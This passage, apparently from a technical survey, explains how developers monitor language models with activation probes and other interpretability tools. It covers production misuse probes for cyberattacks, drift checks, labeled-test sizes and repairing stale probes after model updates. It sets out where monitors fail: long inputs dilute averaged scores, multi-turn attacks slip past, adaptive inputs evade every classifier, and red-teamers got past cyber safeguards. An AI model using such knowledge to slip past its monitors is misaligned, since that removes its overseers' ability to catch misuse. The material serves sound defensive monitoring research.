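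A crosscoder also covers only the models it was trained on. *SharedSAE* (2026) notes that existing joint dictionaries have no way to fit a new model to a frozen dictionary. A developer who updates the chat model again would have to train another crosscoder or use the old one without knowing whether it fits the updated model.

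## Tests built around a production system

Most of the experiments so far used public datasets and open models. A company that runs a commercial model can also test its monitors on real users' requests, and a few companies have published such tests. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind give the fullest account in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes to flag when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's faster and cheaper language models, for help with cyberattacks. Google has since put misuse probes based on this work into its public Gemini products.

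The task is hard because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as people who attack them. The probes use middle-layer activations for every token of the request and don't examine the model's answer.

### A test with no familiar data

Kramár and colleagues made every test set differ from the training and validation data. The harmless training prompts came from users of one Google product, and the harmless validation prompts, which helped set the threshold, came from another product. Those validation prompts were unrelated to coding, while the ordinary requests in the test were all about coding.

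The test also included very long inputs, which were absent from training and validation. The researchers made harmless ones by surrounding real coding requests with code from public repositories, which brought the average length to more than 900,000 tokens. They made long attacks by inserting harmful requests into similar code.

They kept each probe's threshold fixed across all the test sets, so the results include errors from a badly placed threshold. They chose the threshold that minimized a weighted average of error rates, in which a false alarm on an ordinary request counted ten times as much as a missed attack. The paper's overall scores match a weight of 2 for missed attacks in this average instead of the stated 5, so the error rates on individual test sets are a better guide.

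### Why long inputs are difficult

A probe scores every token and then combines the scores into one. Suppose an attack contains 50 suspicious tokens that score +5, and every other token scores −1. In an input of 200 tokens, the mean is (250 − 150)/200, or +0.5. In an input of 20,000 tokens, the mean is about −0.99, almost the same as for a harmless text.

An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but ordinary tokens can still outweigh the suspicious ones if the input is long enough. If each suspicious token gets 50 times the weight of an ordinary one, the weighted mean is +4.7 for an input of 200 tokens but −0.3 for one of 20,000.

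Taking the highest token score instead prevents this dilution, because harmless text can't lower the maximum. But every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless input of 200 tokens raises a false alarm 0.2% of the time, and one of 20,000 tokens does so 18% of the time. Nearly every harmless input of 900,000 tokens would raise one.

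### MultiMax and rolling windows

Kramár and colleagues tried two ways of limiting both errors. Each starts by passing the activation of token *j* through a small neural network, which gives a shorter vector *y<sub>j</sub>*. The MultiMax probe then computes

*f* = Σ<sub>h</sub> max<sub>j</sub> (*v<sub>h</sub>*·*y<sub>j</sub>*),

where each *v<sub>h</sub>* is a learned direction, called a head. Every head finds the token that matches it best, and the probe adds up the results. An input therefore scores highest if it contains several different signs of an attack, which need not be close together.

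The rolling-window probe looks for signs that are close together. It takes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest:

*f* = max<sub>t</sub> [Σ<sub>j</sub> *α<sub>j</sub>v<sub>j</sub>* / Σ<sub>j</sub> *α<sub>j</sub>*], with *j* running from *t* − 9 to *t*.

Here *v<sub>j</sub>* is the score of token *j* and *α<sub>j</sub>* is its attention weight. If the 50 suspicious tokens in the example are consecutive, some window contains only suspicious tokens and averages +5, however long the input is. With equal weights, a single harmless token that scores +5 by accident raises its window only to (5 − 9)/10, or −0.4. Averaging protects less against such accidents if the probe gives most of the weight to the stray token.

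The tables compare these probes with older designs and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers prompted to classify each request. The moving-average probe is a linear probe that uses a method Anthropic researchers proposed in 2025. It averages scores across tokens, giving recent tokens more weight, and keeps the highest average. Only the probe marked "long training" was trained on long inputs.

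| Harmless inputs flagged | Short, coding | Short, security | Multi-turn, security | Long, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.1% | 11.4% | 8.2% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.0% | 16.8% | 75.4% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.1% | 3.3% | 0% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.3% | 4.7% | 3.3% | 7.8% |
| Rolling-window probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, long training | 0.6% | 7.0% | 4.9% | 1.2% |
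| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 19.7% | 0.7% |

| Attacks missed | Short | Multi-turn | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 63.3% | 99.1% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11.4% | 5.4% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 35.9% | 87.9% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 30.5% | 0.4% |
| Rolling-window probe | 8.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% |
| Attention probe, long training | 9.4% | 29.3% | 1.3% |
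| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 13.5% | 6.1% |

The results closely match the arithmetic. The two probes that average over the whole input missed nearly all the long attacks, although they had caught 86% to 90% of the short ones. Their false-alarm rates on long inputs were very low, so an operator who watched only false alarms would not have noticed the missed attacks. MultiMax caught almost every long attack but flagged 7.8% of long harmless inputs. The rolling-window probe did well on both long attacks and long harmless inputs, and the researchers selected it for further experiments.

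Kramár and colleagues also searched for probe designs automatically, using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their scores. It tried about 2,500 designs, and the two they took from the search both combine tokens much as MultiMax does.

### What a better design did not fix

Training on long inputs also works, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The activations for inputs of up to a million tokens don't fit in the processors' memory, so the system has to keep moving them in and out. A developer who retrains its probes for every new model would pay this cost each time. The rolling-window design gets similar results on long inputs without this cost.

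Conversations that become harmful only over several turns remained difficult to detect. The rolling-window probe missed 26% of them. Training on long inputs reduced the attention probe's miss rate only from 36% to 29%. The moving-average probe missed only 5%, but it also flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations about security. A lack of data may be part of the reason, since only 41 of the 3,175 examples in the published training mix were multi-turn attacks. The rates for harmless conversations are also imprecise, because the test set probably contained just 61 of them (every rate is a multiple of 1/61).

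Inputs that someone has deliberately adapted to avoid detection remained a problem for every classifier, including the language models.

A probe's accuracy also depends on chance in training. Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times from different random starting points, or seeds, and kept the probe that did best on the validation data. MultiMax's overall test error was 7.6% for the median seed, 5.4% for the seed they kept and 2.9% for the seed that did best on the test. Evidently, validation data that differ from the test data aren't a reliable guide to the best seed. The rolling-window probe was much steadier, with an error of 2.7% for the median seed and 2.6% for the one they kept. Retraining an unstable design for a new model could therefore produce a noticeably worse monitor even if nothing is wrong with the data.

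### Asking a language model when the probe is unsure

The rolling-window probe had an overall error of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the two in a cascade with two thresholds. The system lets a request through if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the upper one. Only requests with scores in between go to the language model.

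The best cascade had a lower error than either classifier alone, which is possible because the two classifiers make different mistakes. For example, Flash wrongly flagged about twice as many short security questions as the probe but missed far fewer multi-turn attacks. At one setting, the cascade matched or beat Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. The size of the advantage is uncertain, since most of the confidence intervals overlap. The paper gives the share of requests that reach Flash at the lowest-error setting as 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

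A cascade can correct a probe's uncertain answers but not its confident mistakes. Suppose the system sends requests with scores between −0.8 and +0.8 to the language model. With the simple averaging probe from the earlier example, the 200-token attack scores +0.5, so the language model checks it. The same attack in 20,000 tokens scores −0.99, so the system lets it through unchecked. The same can happen after a model update that lowers every score. The cascade would then send the wrong requests to the language model, and its running costs might even fall.

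Anthropic uses a related design in which the language model checks everything the probe flags. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that more false alarms from the probe are then acceptable, because a flagged user gets a closer check instead of a refusal. For example, if the probe flags 5% of harmless exchanges and the language model confirms 2% of those, 0.1% of harmless exchanges end in a refusal. But the system still misses any attack that the probe doesn't flag.

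In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), this kind of system used less than a fortieth as much computation as a single large classifier, and an eighth as much as a cascade without probes. Human testers spent over 1,700 hours trying to defeat it, and none found a method that reliably extracted detailed answers to all the target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These results aren't directly comparable with Google's because, as *AI Safety at the Frontier* points out, Anthropic's probes draw on all layers and examine the answer as well as the request, and Google's task of detecting cyberattacks is harder.

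### How developers train and check probes in service

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes probes that already monitor a widely used product. These "activation classifiers" run while the two larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, are writing. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether to block it. OpenAI trains and tunes these classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

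This practice avoids the risk of reusing a frozen probe on a new model. But developers also change models after launch. OpenAI notes in the same document that its comparison scores for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ from the scores at launch. In describing the classifiers, OpenAI doesn't say whether it trains a new one for each snapshot.

OpenAI tested its monitoring system on difficult examples that experts had checked, some taken from real traffic and some synthetic. It caught 94.8% of the high-risk cases in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. These figures cover the whole system, so they don't measure how well the probes work on their own. OpenAI gives no false-positive rate with them.

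OpenAI also pays outside testers to attack its safeguards, and continues these tests after launch. Testers from the UK AI Security Institute got past the cyber safeguards in every round before launch, often within hours. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes rerunning all the attacks found in earlier rounds against the safeguards for its next model, along with a new round of attacks. Rerunning old attacks is a good way to detect that a safeguard has weakened, but only against attacks already found.

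The most detailed figures by type of data come from Reflection AI. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the company's Beam model, using about a million labeled passages from sessions in which an AI agent uses software tools. The probe handles long inputs in another way, by updating a running summary of the session at every token. The researchers set its thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, then kept them fixed.

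| Test data | Harmful sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attacks and harmless counterparts | 97.8% | 2.5% |
| Data from deployment | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| Handshake (outside supplier) | 98.1% | 9.6% |
| Gray Swan (outside supplier) | 89.8% | 19.3% |
| SWE-chat (real coding sessions) | none included | 0.6% |

The false-alarm rate on the whole test set was 5.4%, close to the target, but rates on parts of it ranged from 2.5% to about 19%. The highest rate is uncertain, with a standard error of almost nine percentage points. With stricter thresholds, set to flag 1% of harmless validation sessions, the probe caught 92% of harmful synthetic sessions but only 73% of harmful deployment sessions. A developer that tested only on synthetic attacks would have overestimated how well the probe detects harmful sessions in deployment. Unfamiliarity with deployment data can't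 be the main reason for the difference, because more than half of the training conversations came from deployment.

The low rate on SWE-chat is encouraging because some of its sessions were about a million tokens long, while the training sessions were at most 221,000. Alfano and colleagues leave open whether the probe would work in other deployed systems.

### Error rates on live traffic

Even data from deployment are only a sample that someone has selected and labeled. Developers have published very little about error rates on live traffic, and the share of attacks missed is hard for them to measure. They can estimate false alarms by reviewing flagged requests, but missed attacks are among the requests that nobody reviews. If one request in 100,000 is an attack, a random sample would need about 10 million requests to include 100 attacks. Test sets with a large share of attacks avoid this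 problem, but they can't show how common each kind of attack is in practice, or how often ordinary features of real messages, such as typing errors, hide an attack.

Developers have also published almost nothing on how a probe's error rates change over months of use. The Gemini, GPT-5.6 and Beam results each describe a system at about the time its developer built or launched it. After launch, users find new uses for a model and attackers learn which requests get through, so a probe can become less accurate even if the model stays the same.

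## How to detect that a tool has stopped being faithful

A developer has several ways to check a frozen tool that is already in use. The easy ones measure whether activations or inputs have changed. Such a change often accompanies a failure but doesn't prove one. Only new ablations or new labels show whether the tool still works, and both take much more effort.

### Drift in activations and scores

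The cheapest check compares current activations with those from the tool's training data. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

D(*h*) = √((*h* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − μ)),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the old activations. It judges each deviation by the usual spread in that direction. If two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, a deviation of 5 in the first gives a distance of only 0.5, while a deviation of 0.5 in the other gives a distance of 5.

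EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tested this measure on versions of Mistral 7B that it had fine-tuned to answer questions as accurately as they could when the prompt contained a name from one list, and to follow an unreliable rule when the name came from another. The detector was trained only on easy questions that the model had answered accurately. It then had to pick out the rule-based answers among harder questions with unfamiliar names. Its average AUROC over ten datasets was 0.87. It scored at least 0.988 on seven of them, so the other three averaged just under 0.6. A related method that could examine the whole batch of new activations at once averaged 0.94.

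Harmless changes also move activations. In EleutherAI's dataset about city populations, the harder questions had visibly different activations from the easy ones even when the model was answering normally. Tsatsos's probes worked almost as well after distillation turned the safety direction by more than 30 degrees, so an alarm based on rotation would have been a false alarm. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (Decker, Thon and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about machine learning in general. A feature that is important to a model can drift harmlessly, because the model may be robust to that particular change.

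Amazon and Google offer services that monitor a model's attribution scores and treat changes in them as a possible sign of worse performance. Decker and colleagues warn that attribution methods can themselves become unreliable on drifted inputs. Their method tries to isolate the harmful part of the drift. It matches new inputs to old ones so that the total difference is as small as possible. It then restores parts of the old inputs and calculates how much each part contributes to an estimated loss of performance. If a camera has specks on its lens, for example, the method might show that only the specks in one area of the image matter.

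For a probe, drift in the scores is more informative than drift in the activations, because a movement that leaves the score unchanged can't change the probe's decision. Shire and Kim built a check that needs only the benign prompts the developer originally used to set the threshold. The developer runs them through the updated model and calculates the mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁ of the new scores. If scores are roughly normal, the false-positive rate has changed by a factor of

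*G* = Φ̄((*T* − μ₁)/σ₁) / Φ̄((*T* − μ₀)/σ₀),

where *T* is the threshold, μ₀ and σ₀ describe the old scores, and Φ̄(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *z*. Suppose the old scores had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold of 2.33 let through 1% of false alarms. If the update raises the mean to 0.3 and the standard deviation to 1.1, the expected rate is 3.25% and *G* is about 3.3. Counting the prompts above the threshold would be more direct. But with 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the count depends on about ten of them, while the mean and standard deviation use them all.

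The check raises an alarm if *G* is at least 2 or at most 0.5. Shire and Kim tried it on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer. It flagged 92% of the cases in which the measured false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and correctly left 90% of the others unflagged. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which detects any change in the distribution of scores, flagged more of the failures but left only 54% of the other cases unflagged. A rule based on changes in AUROC flagged just 2% of the failures.

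A drop in a probe's false-positive rate can also be a warning sign. In the Mistral update that halved a probe's recall, the false-positive rate fell to 5.5% of its old value. But testing on benign prompts won't reveal the problem if an update lowers the probe's scores only on harmful prompts.

### Reconstruction error and the energy score

A sparse dictionary provides its own measure of drift, because its reconstruction error tends to rise on activations unlike those it learned from. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine this error with a measure of how surprising the active features are. Their energy score for an activation *x* is

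*F*(*x*) = ‖*x* − *Dz*‖²/*s* + Σ<sub>i</sub> *z<sub>i</sub>* log((1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)/*p<sub>i</sub>*).

*Dz* is the dictionary's reconstruction, *s* is the median error on its training data, *z<sub>i</sub>* is the strength of feature *i*, and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of training examples on which that feature was active. A feature with a strength of 3 that was active on 1% of training examples adds 3 × log 99, or 13.8, while one that was active on half of them adds nothing.

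By this formula, the reconstruction term should be around 1 on familiar text. The average energy score on the training data was 528, so the score seems to depend almost entirely on which features are active.

Suresh and colleagues tested the score on a small version of GPT-2 that they had trained on simple stories without typos. When they added a typo to half the words, the average score rose from 528 to 569. It was 558 for modern poetry and 600 for Shakespeare. The table shows how well three measures separated clean stories from stories with typos. Entropy measures the model's uncertainty.

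| Measure | AUROC, typos in 20% of words | AUROC, typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

At the lower rate of typos, no two measures had a correlation above 0.09, so they hardly agreed on which texts were unusual. A threshold two standard deviations above the training average correctly classified 97.7% of clean stories and 99.8% of stories with typos in 80% of their words. But the best threshold depends on the kind and size of the shift, which an operator doesn't know in advance.

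The energy score works without anyone interpreting the features. Dictionaries trained from different random starting points learn different features, yet they gave nearly identical results. However, the method requires a dictionary whose number of active features can vary between inputs. The scores of clean and misspelled stories also overlapped more for Llama-3.1-8B, probably because its training data contained many typos.

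An unusual input doesn't necessarily make a tool fail. In David and colleagues' tests, typos near the end of a message hurt a final-token probe much more than probes that combined the whole message, though the message's energy score would be the same for either kind of probe. Lim and colleagues' frozen dictionaries tended to score higher for faithfulness on new text than on their training corpora.

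The score can also miss a failure. Suppose fine-tuning swaps two directions in the model, so that the direction for medicine now represents law and vice versa. If the topics are equally common and equally strong, the reconstruction error stays the same and each feature is active as often as before. The average energy score doesn't change, although both features' labels are now wrong. To detect the swap, the developer could run the same texts through both versions of the model and compare each feature's strength on each text.

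Repairing the reconstruction can leave damaged features behind too, as it did in Gupte and colleagues' Pythia models.

### Estimating an explainer's error

Amortized explainers have no reconstruction error to monitor, but *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) introduces two ways to estimate which of their outputs are poor.

Their "deep uncertainty" measures disagreement among copies of the explainer. They train it *k* times from different random starting points and calculate

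*s*<sub>deep</sub>(*x*) = (1/*dk*) Σ<sub>i</sub> Var(φ<sub>i</sub>¹(*x*), …, φ<sub>i</sub><sup>k</sup>(*x*)),

where *d* is the number of features and φ<sub>i</sub><sup>j</sup>(*x*) is the score that copy *j* gives to feature *i*. Suppose three copies give the word "great" scores of 2.4, 2.5 and 2.6 in one review, and 0.5, 2.5 and 4.5 in another. The average is the same, but the variance is 0.007 in the first review and 2.67 in the other, so the second explanation is much less certain.

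Disagreement between the copies reveals inputs where the training data didn't settle the answer, but it misses errors that all the copies share. Because the copies learn from the same examples, a systematic bias in those examples, or a shortcut that works on all of them, will tend to affect every copy. Comparing repeated answers from an activation oracle also misses errors that the answers share.

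The experiments used 20 copies, which makes training expensive. "Learned uncertainty" needs only one extra network, *s*, trained to predict the explainer's error. Training minimizes

Σ<sub>x</sub> |*s*(*x*) − ℓ(*A*(*x*), *MC*(*x*))|².

*A*(*x*) is the amortized explanation, *MC*(*x*) is a Monte Carlo estimate of the Shapley values from a limited number of samples, and ℓ is the mean squared difference between the two.

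Because the target is an estimate, the network learns to predict sampling noise as well as the explainer's error. If the two are independent, they add up on average. An explanation with an error of 1 and noise of 9 then has an average target of 10, while one with an error of 4 and noise of 2 has an average target of 6, so the network would rank the better explanation as worse.

### Falling back on Monte Carlo estimates

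Monteiro Paes and colleagues use either kind of uncertainty to decide which explanations need more work. The user chooses a coverage α, the share of inputs that will receive the fast explanation unchanged. They then set the threshold to the lowest value *t* for which at least a share α of the inputs in a calibration set have an uncertainty of *t* or less. If ten calibration inputs have uncertainties of 1, 2, ..., 10, a coverage of 80% puts the threshold at 8.

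An input above the threshold receives a blend of the fast explanation and a new Monte Carlo estimate:

λ*A*(*x*) + (1 − λ)*MC*(*x*).

To choose λ, the method groups calibration inputs with similar uncertainty. For each group, it finds the weight that brings the blends closest to another Monte Carlo estimate, *MC′*:

λ = Σ (*MC* − *MC′*)·(*MC* − *A*) / Σ ‖*MC* − *A*‖².

For one input and one feature, if *A* = 2, *MC* = 5 and *MC′* = 4, then λ = (1 × 3)/3² = 1/3 and the blend is 4. In a larger group, much of the noise in *MC′* averages out.

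If a Monte Carlo estimate takes *n* runs of the model, each input takes an average of 1 + (1 − α)*n* runs, counting the fast explanation as one run. With *n* = 100 and a coverage α of 80%, this is 21 runs.

The researchers tested the method on two tabular and two text datasets. They calculated reference Shapley values with many more runs and measured the mean squared error of the fast explanations against these values. The last column of the table follows from the other two columns.

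| Dataset | All inputs | Half with the lowest uncertainty | Other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.014 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| News (popularity of articles) | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.039 |
| Yelp (reviews) | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Toxigen (toxic text) | 0.032 | 0.007 | 0.057 |

On Adult and Toxigen, the more uncertain half of the explanations had about eight times the error of the other half, but on News it had only about one and a half times the error. On the two text datasets, ranking explanations by learned uncertainty identified the poor ones almost as well as ranking them by their true error.

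On News and Toxigen, the Monte Carlo estimates were less accurate than the fast explanations. Replacing uncertain fast explanations with them increased the average error, while blending the two reduced it. On Yelp, blending for 20% of the reviews raised the average rank correlation with the reference explanations from 0.2 to just over 0.3, which is still weak. Some explanations with a large squared error still ranked the features well.

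### When the error estimate goes out of date

In these experiments, the calibration and test inputs came from the same datasets. With new kinds of input, the threshold may no longer give the chosen coverage. If every uncertainty in the example with values from 1 to 10 rises by 3, half the inputs exceed the threshold of 8, and the average number of runs rises from 21 to 51. An operator would probably notice this, and the share of inputs above the threshold is itself a useful warning sign.

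An explainer is more dangerous when it becomes wrong but its estimated uncertainty stays low. The network that estimates the error is also frozen and was trained on the same data as the explainer, so it may fail on the same unfamiliar inputs.

A change in the model being explained is even harder to detect this way. For tabular data, neither the explainer nor the uncertainty network uses the model's activations, so if the model changes, both still return the same output for the same input and class, even if the correct explanation is now different. The retrained copies also agree as closely as before. The versions for text use the model's embeddings, so their outputs can at least change.

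Statistical guarantees don't stop a probe from becoming unreliable when inputs change. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) calibrates the error rates of a probe that predicts when a robot's control model will fail. The guarantees assume that calibration and test cases are exchangeable, meaning they differ only by chance, and the guarantees weaken as the test cases shift further from the calibration cases.

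### Comparing with fresh ablations

New ablations test faithfulness directly because they use the current model and inputs. The operator takes a random sample of recent inputs, removes parts of each one, and compares the measured effects with the tool's predictions. For a sparse dictionary, the operator removes features instead. The sample should include inputs with low estimated uncertainty, because the uncertainty estimate would not flag failures on those.

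If the reference is a Monte Carlo estimate, some of the disagreement will be noise. Two independent, unbiased estimates *M*₁ and *M*₂ for each input are enough to subtract it:

error of the explainer = E‖*A* − *M*₁‖² − ½E‖*M*₁ − *M*₂‖².

Suppose the average squared difference is 10 between the explainer and an estimate, and 18 between two estimates. Noise in a single estimate accounts for half of the 18, or 9, so the remaining 1 of the 10 is the explainer's own error.

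Such a check can be practical for a small model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used about 8,000 runs per text for their reference explanations, and 4,000 Yelp reviews took 20 hours on one processor. At that rate, a sample of 200 reviews would take an hour. The same number of runs would take far more computation with a large language model.

A random sample of 200 explanations can miss rare failures. If 1% of explanations are badly wrong, the sample has a 13% chance of containing none of them. Rerunning ablations also can't show whether the method of removal makes sense. EVAL-X addresses part of that problem, but it can also go out of date.

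### Why unlabeled data are not enough

Ablations need no labels because the correct answer comes from the model itself. But a monitor's accuracy depends on facts about the requests that the model may not encode. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that unlabeled data can't determine a classifier's accuracy without further assumptions, even when the old labeled distribution and the frequency of each new input are known exactly. Those assumptions must be strong enough to determine how likely each label is for each new input.

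For example, suppose a monitor flags every request that mentions an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a security flaw. In the old traffic, 200 of every 1,000 requests mention one, and 180 of those are harmful. None of the other requests is harmful, so the monitor is right 98% of the time. Later, 500 of every 1,000 requests mention an exploit. There are at least two possible reasons:

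- Attackers have discovered the service, and 450 of the 500 requests are harmful. The monitor's accuracy is 95%.
- A university has started a course on computer security, and its students send the 300 extra requests for their homework. Only 180 of the 500 are harmful, and accuracy is 68%.

An attacker and a student could ask for the same code in exactly the same words. The activations, the monitor's scores and its confidence would then be identical, so no calculation from them could tell the two cases apart.

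The estimated accuracy depends on which standard assumption we make about the shift. Under covariate shift, a request that mentions an exploit is as likely to be harmful as before, which gives an accuracy of 95%. Under label shift, harmful and harmless requests each look the same as before, and only their proportions change. Only 20 of the 820 harmless requests used to mention exploits, so under this assumption nearly all the new mentions must come from attackers, and the estimated accuracy is 98.75%. Neither assumption holds if the extra requests come from students.

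Garg and colleagues also propose a practical method, average thresholded confidence. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old examples below it equals the classifier's error rate on those examples. If the classifier was wrong on 10% of the old examples and 10% had a confidence below 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 25% of the new inputs fall below 0.7, the estimated error rate is 25%. On a range of image and text benchmarks, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

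The method assumes that the link between confidence and error stays the same after the shift. It would give the same estimate for the attackers and the students. It would also give poor estimates in cases like Sahoo and colleagues' simulated update, where confidence stayed high for most of the errors.

A probe is easier to check when only the model has changed. Whether a request is harmful doesn't depend on the model, so a developer can run the old labeled prompts through the updated model and measure the probe's accuracy without new labels. This doesn't work for probes that judge the model's own answers, because the updated model may answer differently, and someone then has to determine again whether each answer is correct or a lie.

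### How many labeled cases a test needs

A labeled test set measures accuracy directly, but a small one can easily miss a real decline. Let *p*₀ be the old rate and *p*₁ the changed rate that the developer wants to detect. The number of cases needed is approximately

*n* = [(1.645√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]².

The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% in a one-sided test, which looks only for a change in the harmful direction. The 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. For a fall in recall from 90% to 80%, the expression in brackets is (1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4)/0.1, or 8.3, and its square is 69.

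| Change to detect | Labeled cases needed |
|---|---|
| Recall falls from 90% to 80% | 69 true cases |
| Recall falls from 90% to 85% | 253 true cases |
| False-positive rate rises from 1% to 2% | 793 harmless cases |

Published tests often fall short of the last figure. For instance, most of the test sets Duan used had only about 150 benign prompts.

The table treats the old rate as exactly known. If the old recall of 90% comes from a separate sample of the same size, detecting a fall to 80% takes about 157 true cases before the change and another 157 after it. Running the same prompts through both versions of the model is more efficient. Suppose that, of all the prompts, the probe now misses 12% that it used to catch and catches 2% that it used to miss. Then about 85 prompts are enough, because most prompts get the same result twice and only the changes matter.

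Harmless requests are easy to collect from ordinary traffic, but harmful ones may be extremely rare. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, someone would have to label about 690,000 randomly sampled requests to find 69 harmful ones. Developers therefore have to construct most of their harmful examples, which may be easier to detect than real ones, as they were for Alfano and colleagues' probe.

Constructed test cases also go out of date. Attackers find new ways to phrase their requests, so a probe can keep its score on old attacks while it misses current ones. The test prompts may also end up in the training data of a later model. Before Shire and Kim fine-tuned a model on two public safety datasets, they removed 7,598 examples from one and 2,243 from the other because the prompts matched their probe data word for word. A model that has trained on a test prompt may represent it differently from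 a new prompt, so the probe's result on that prompt may be weak evidence of how the probe handles new requests.

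## Repairing a tool and deciding when to check it again

When a check shows that a probe has gone stale, the developer can train a new one on the updated model, but a repair that takes fewer resources may be enough. Duan ranked the options by the resources they require and recorded the least demanding one that fixed each stale probe.

### Duan's repair ladder

The simplest option is to keep using the probe as it is. The next simplest is label-free realignment, which leaves the probe unchanged and translates the updated model's activations into the old model's coordinates. The developer runs the same unlabeled texts through both versions of the model and fits a map *A* that turns each new activation *h′* into something close to the old activation for the same text. The probe then scores *Ah′* instead of *h′*.

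For example, if an update rotated every activation by 90 degrees, the paired activations would show the rotation and *A* would reverse it. This doesn't require labels for which texts are harmful.

The more extensive repairs need labels. Score calibration adjusts the probe's scores, a few-label head is a small classifier trained on a handful of new labeled examples, and the most extensive repair retrains the whole probe.

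Duan tried the ladder on 216 combinations of probe and update. The probe needed no repair in 105 of them, and realignment fixed the other 111. Privacy probes needed repair in 51 of 54 cases, compared with 27 for harmful requests, 24 for high-stakes situations and 9 for refusal. Realignment brought the privacy probes back to an AUROC between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. The probes got much worse when Duan shuffled the pairs or used a random rotation, so the recovery came from matching each text with itself.

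The 111 out of 111 figure depends on a lenient criterion. A repair counted as successful if it regained at least half of the lost AUROC or brought the probe back above 0.70, so a probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.69 would have counted as repaired at 0.71. The average results are far better than this, but they are for the best label-free repair, and individual probes may have recovered less.

Duan also never compared the later repairs, because the first one always passed. Score calibration would probably not have won that comparison anyway, since it normally keeps scores in the same order and so can't change AUROC. It could, however, fix a threshold that no longer suits the scores.

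### Realignment or retraining

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* helps explain why a simple map can be enough to realign a probe. If two models give identical output scores for every input, then under mild conditions their final-layer activations differ only by an invertible linear map and a constant shift. Every linear probe for one model therefore has an exact counterpart for the other. The theorem doesn't guarantee that realignment will work after an update, because fine-tuning changes the outputs and most probes use middle layers. But an approximate version shows that if two models have similar outputs, such a map nearly aligns their final-layer activations.

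Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, tried realignment on a harder problem, moving probes between six separate models from four families. For each of 30 pairs, they fitted a rotation using 600 unlabeled sentences. Mean-shift probes, whose weights are the difference between the two class averages, transferred best. They kept 94% to 99.5% of the above-chance AUROC of a mean-shift probe trained on the new model on three of the four main tasks, and 86% on the fourth, TruthfulQA.

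Realignment worked less well when the label depended on the model's own behavior. One probe predicted whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user. Trained by logistic regression, the usual method, it scored 0.82 on its original model and 0.62 after being realigned to another. The mean-shift version fell from 0.78 to 0.71. Two models often react differently to the same prompt, so part of the loss came from changed labels, which no map between the models can repair. Changed labels accounted for 31% of the mean-shift probe's loss on all the prompts and 98% on a subset.

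A map that matches the activations more closely can still be a worse repair. Alpman and Altun compared rotations with more flexible maps, including regression and neural networks. With 20,000 sentences, the flexible maps explained 58% to 66% of the variance in the activations, compared with 41% for a rotation with the best scaling, but probes worked better with the rotation.

The reason is that regression shrinks directions in which the sentences vary little. With a penalty of 1, ridge regression multiplies a direction with variance 100 by 100/101, or 0.99, and a direction with variance 1 by 1/2. A probe that relies on the second direction loses half its signal, while any noise it picks up from the first direction barely shrinks. In Alpman and Altun's data, the quarter of the directions with the most variance held 97% of the variance of the neutral sentences, but about 40% of the mathematics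 probe's weight (measured by squared length) lay outside that quarter. A realignment can therefore match activations with low error and still damage the probe, so a developer should judge it by testing the probe.

Anyone who can run that test probably doesn't need realignment. If the probe classifies prompts, its old labels are still correct after a model update, so the developer can use them to train a new probe. Duan puts retraining at the top of the ladder because labels are expensive to collect, but here they already exist. Alpman and Altun recommend retraining whenever the original texts are available. Their realigned probes were only as good as new ones trained on a few labeled examples, from at most 4 on XSTest to 57 on the mathematics task.

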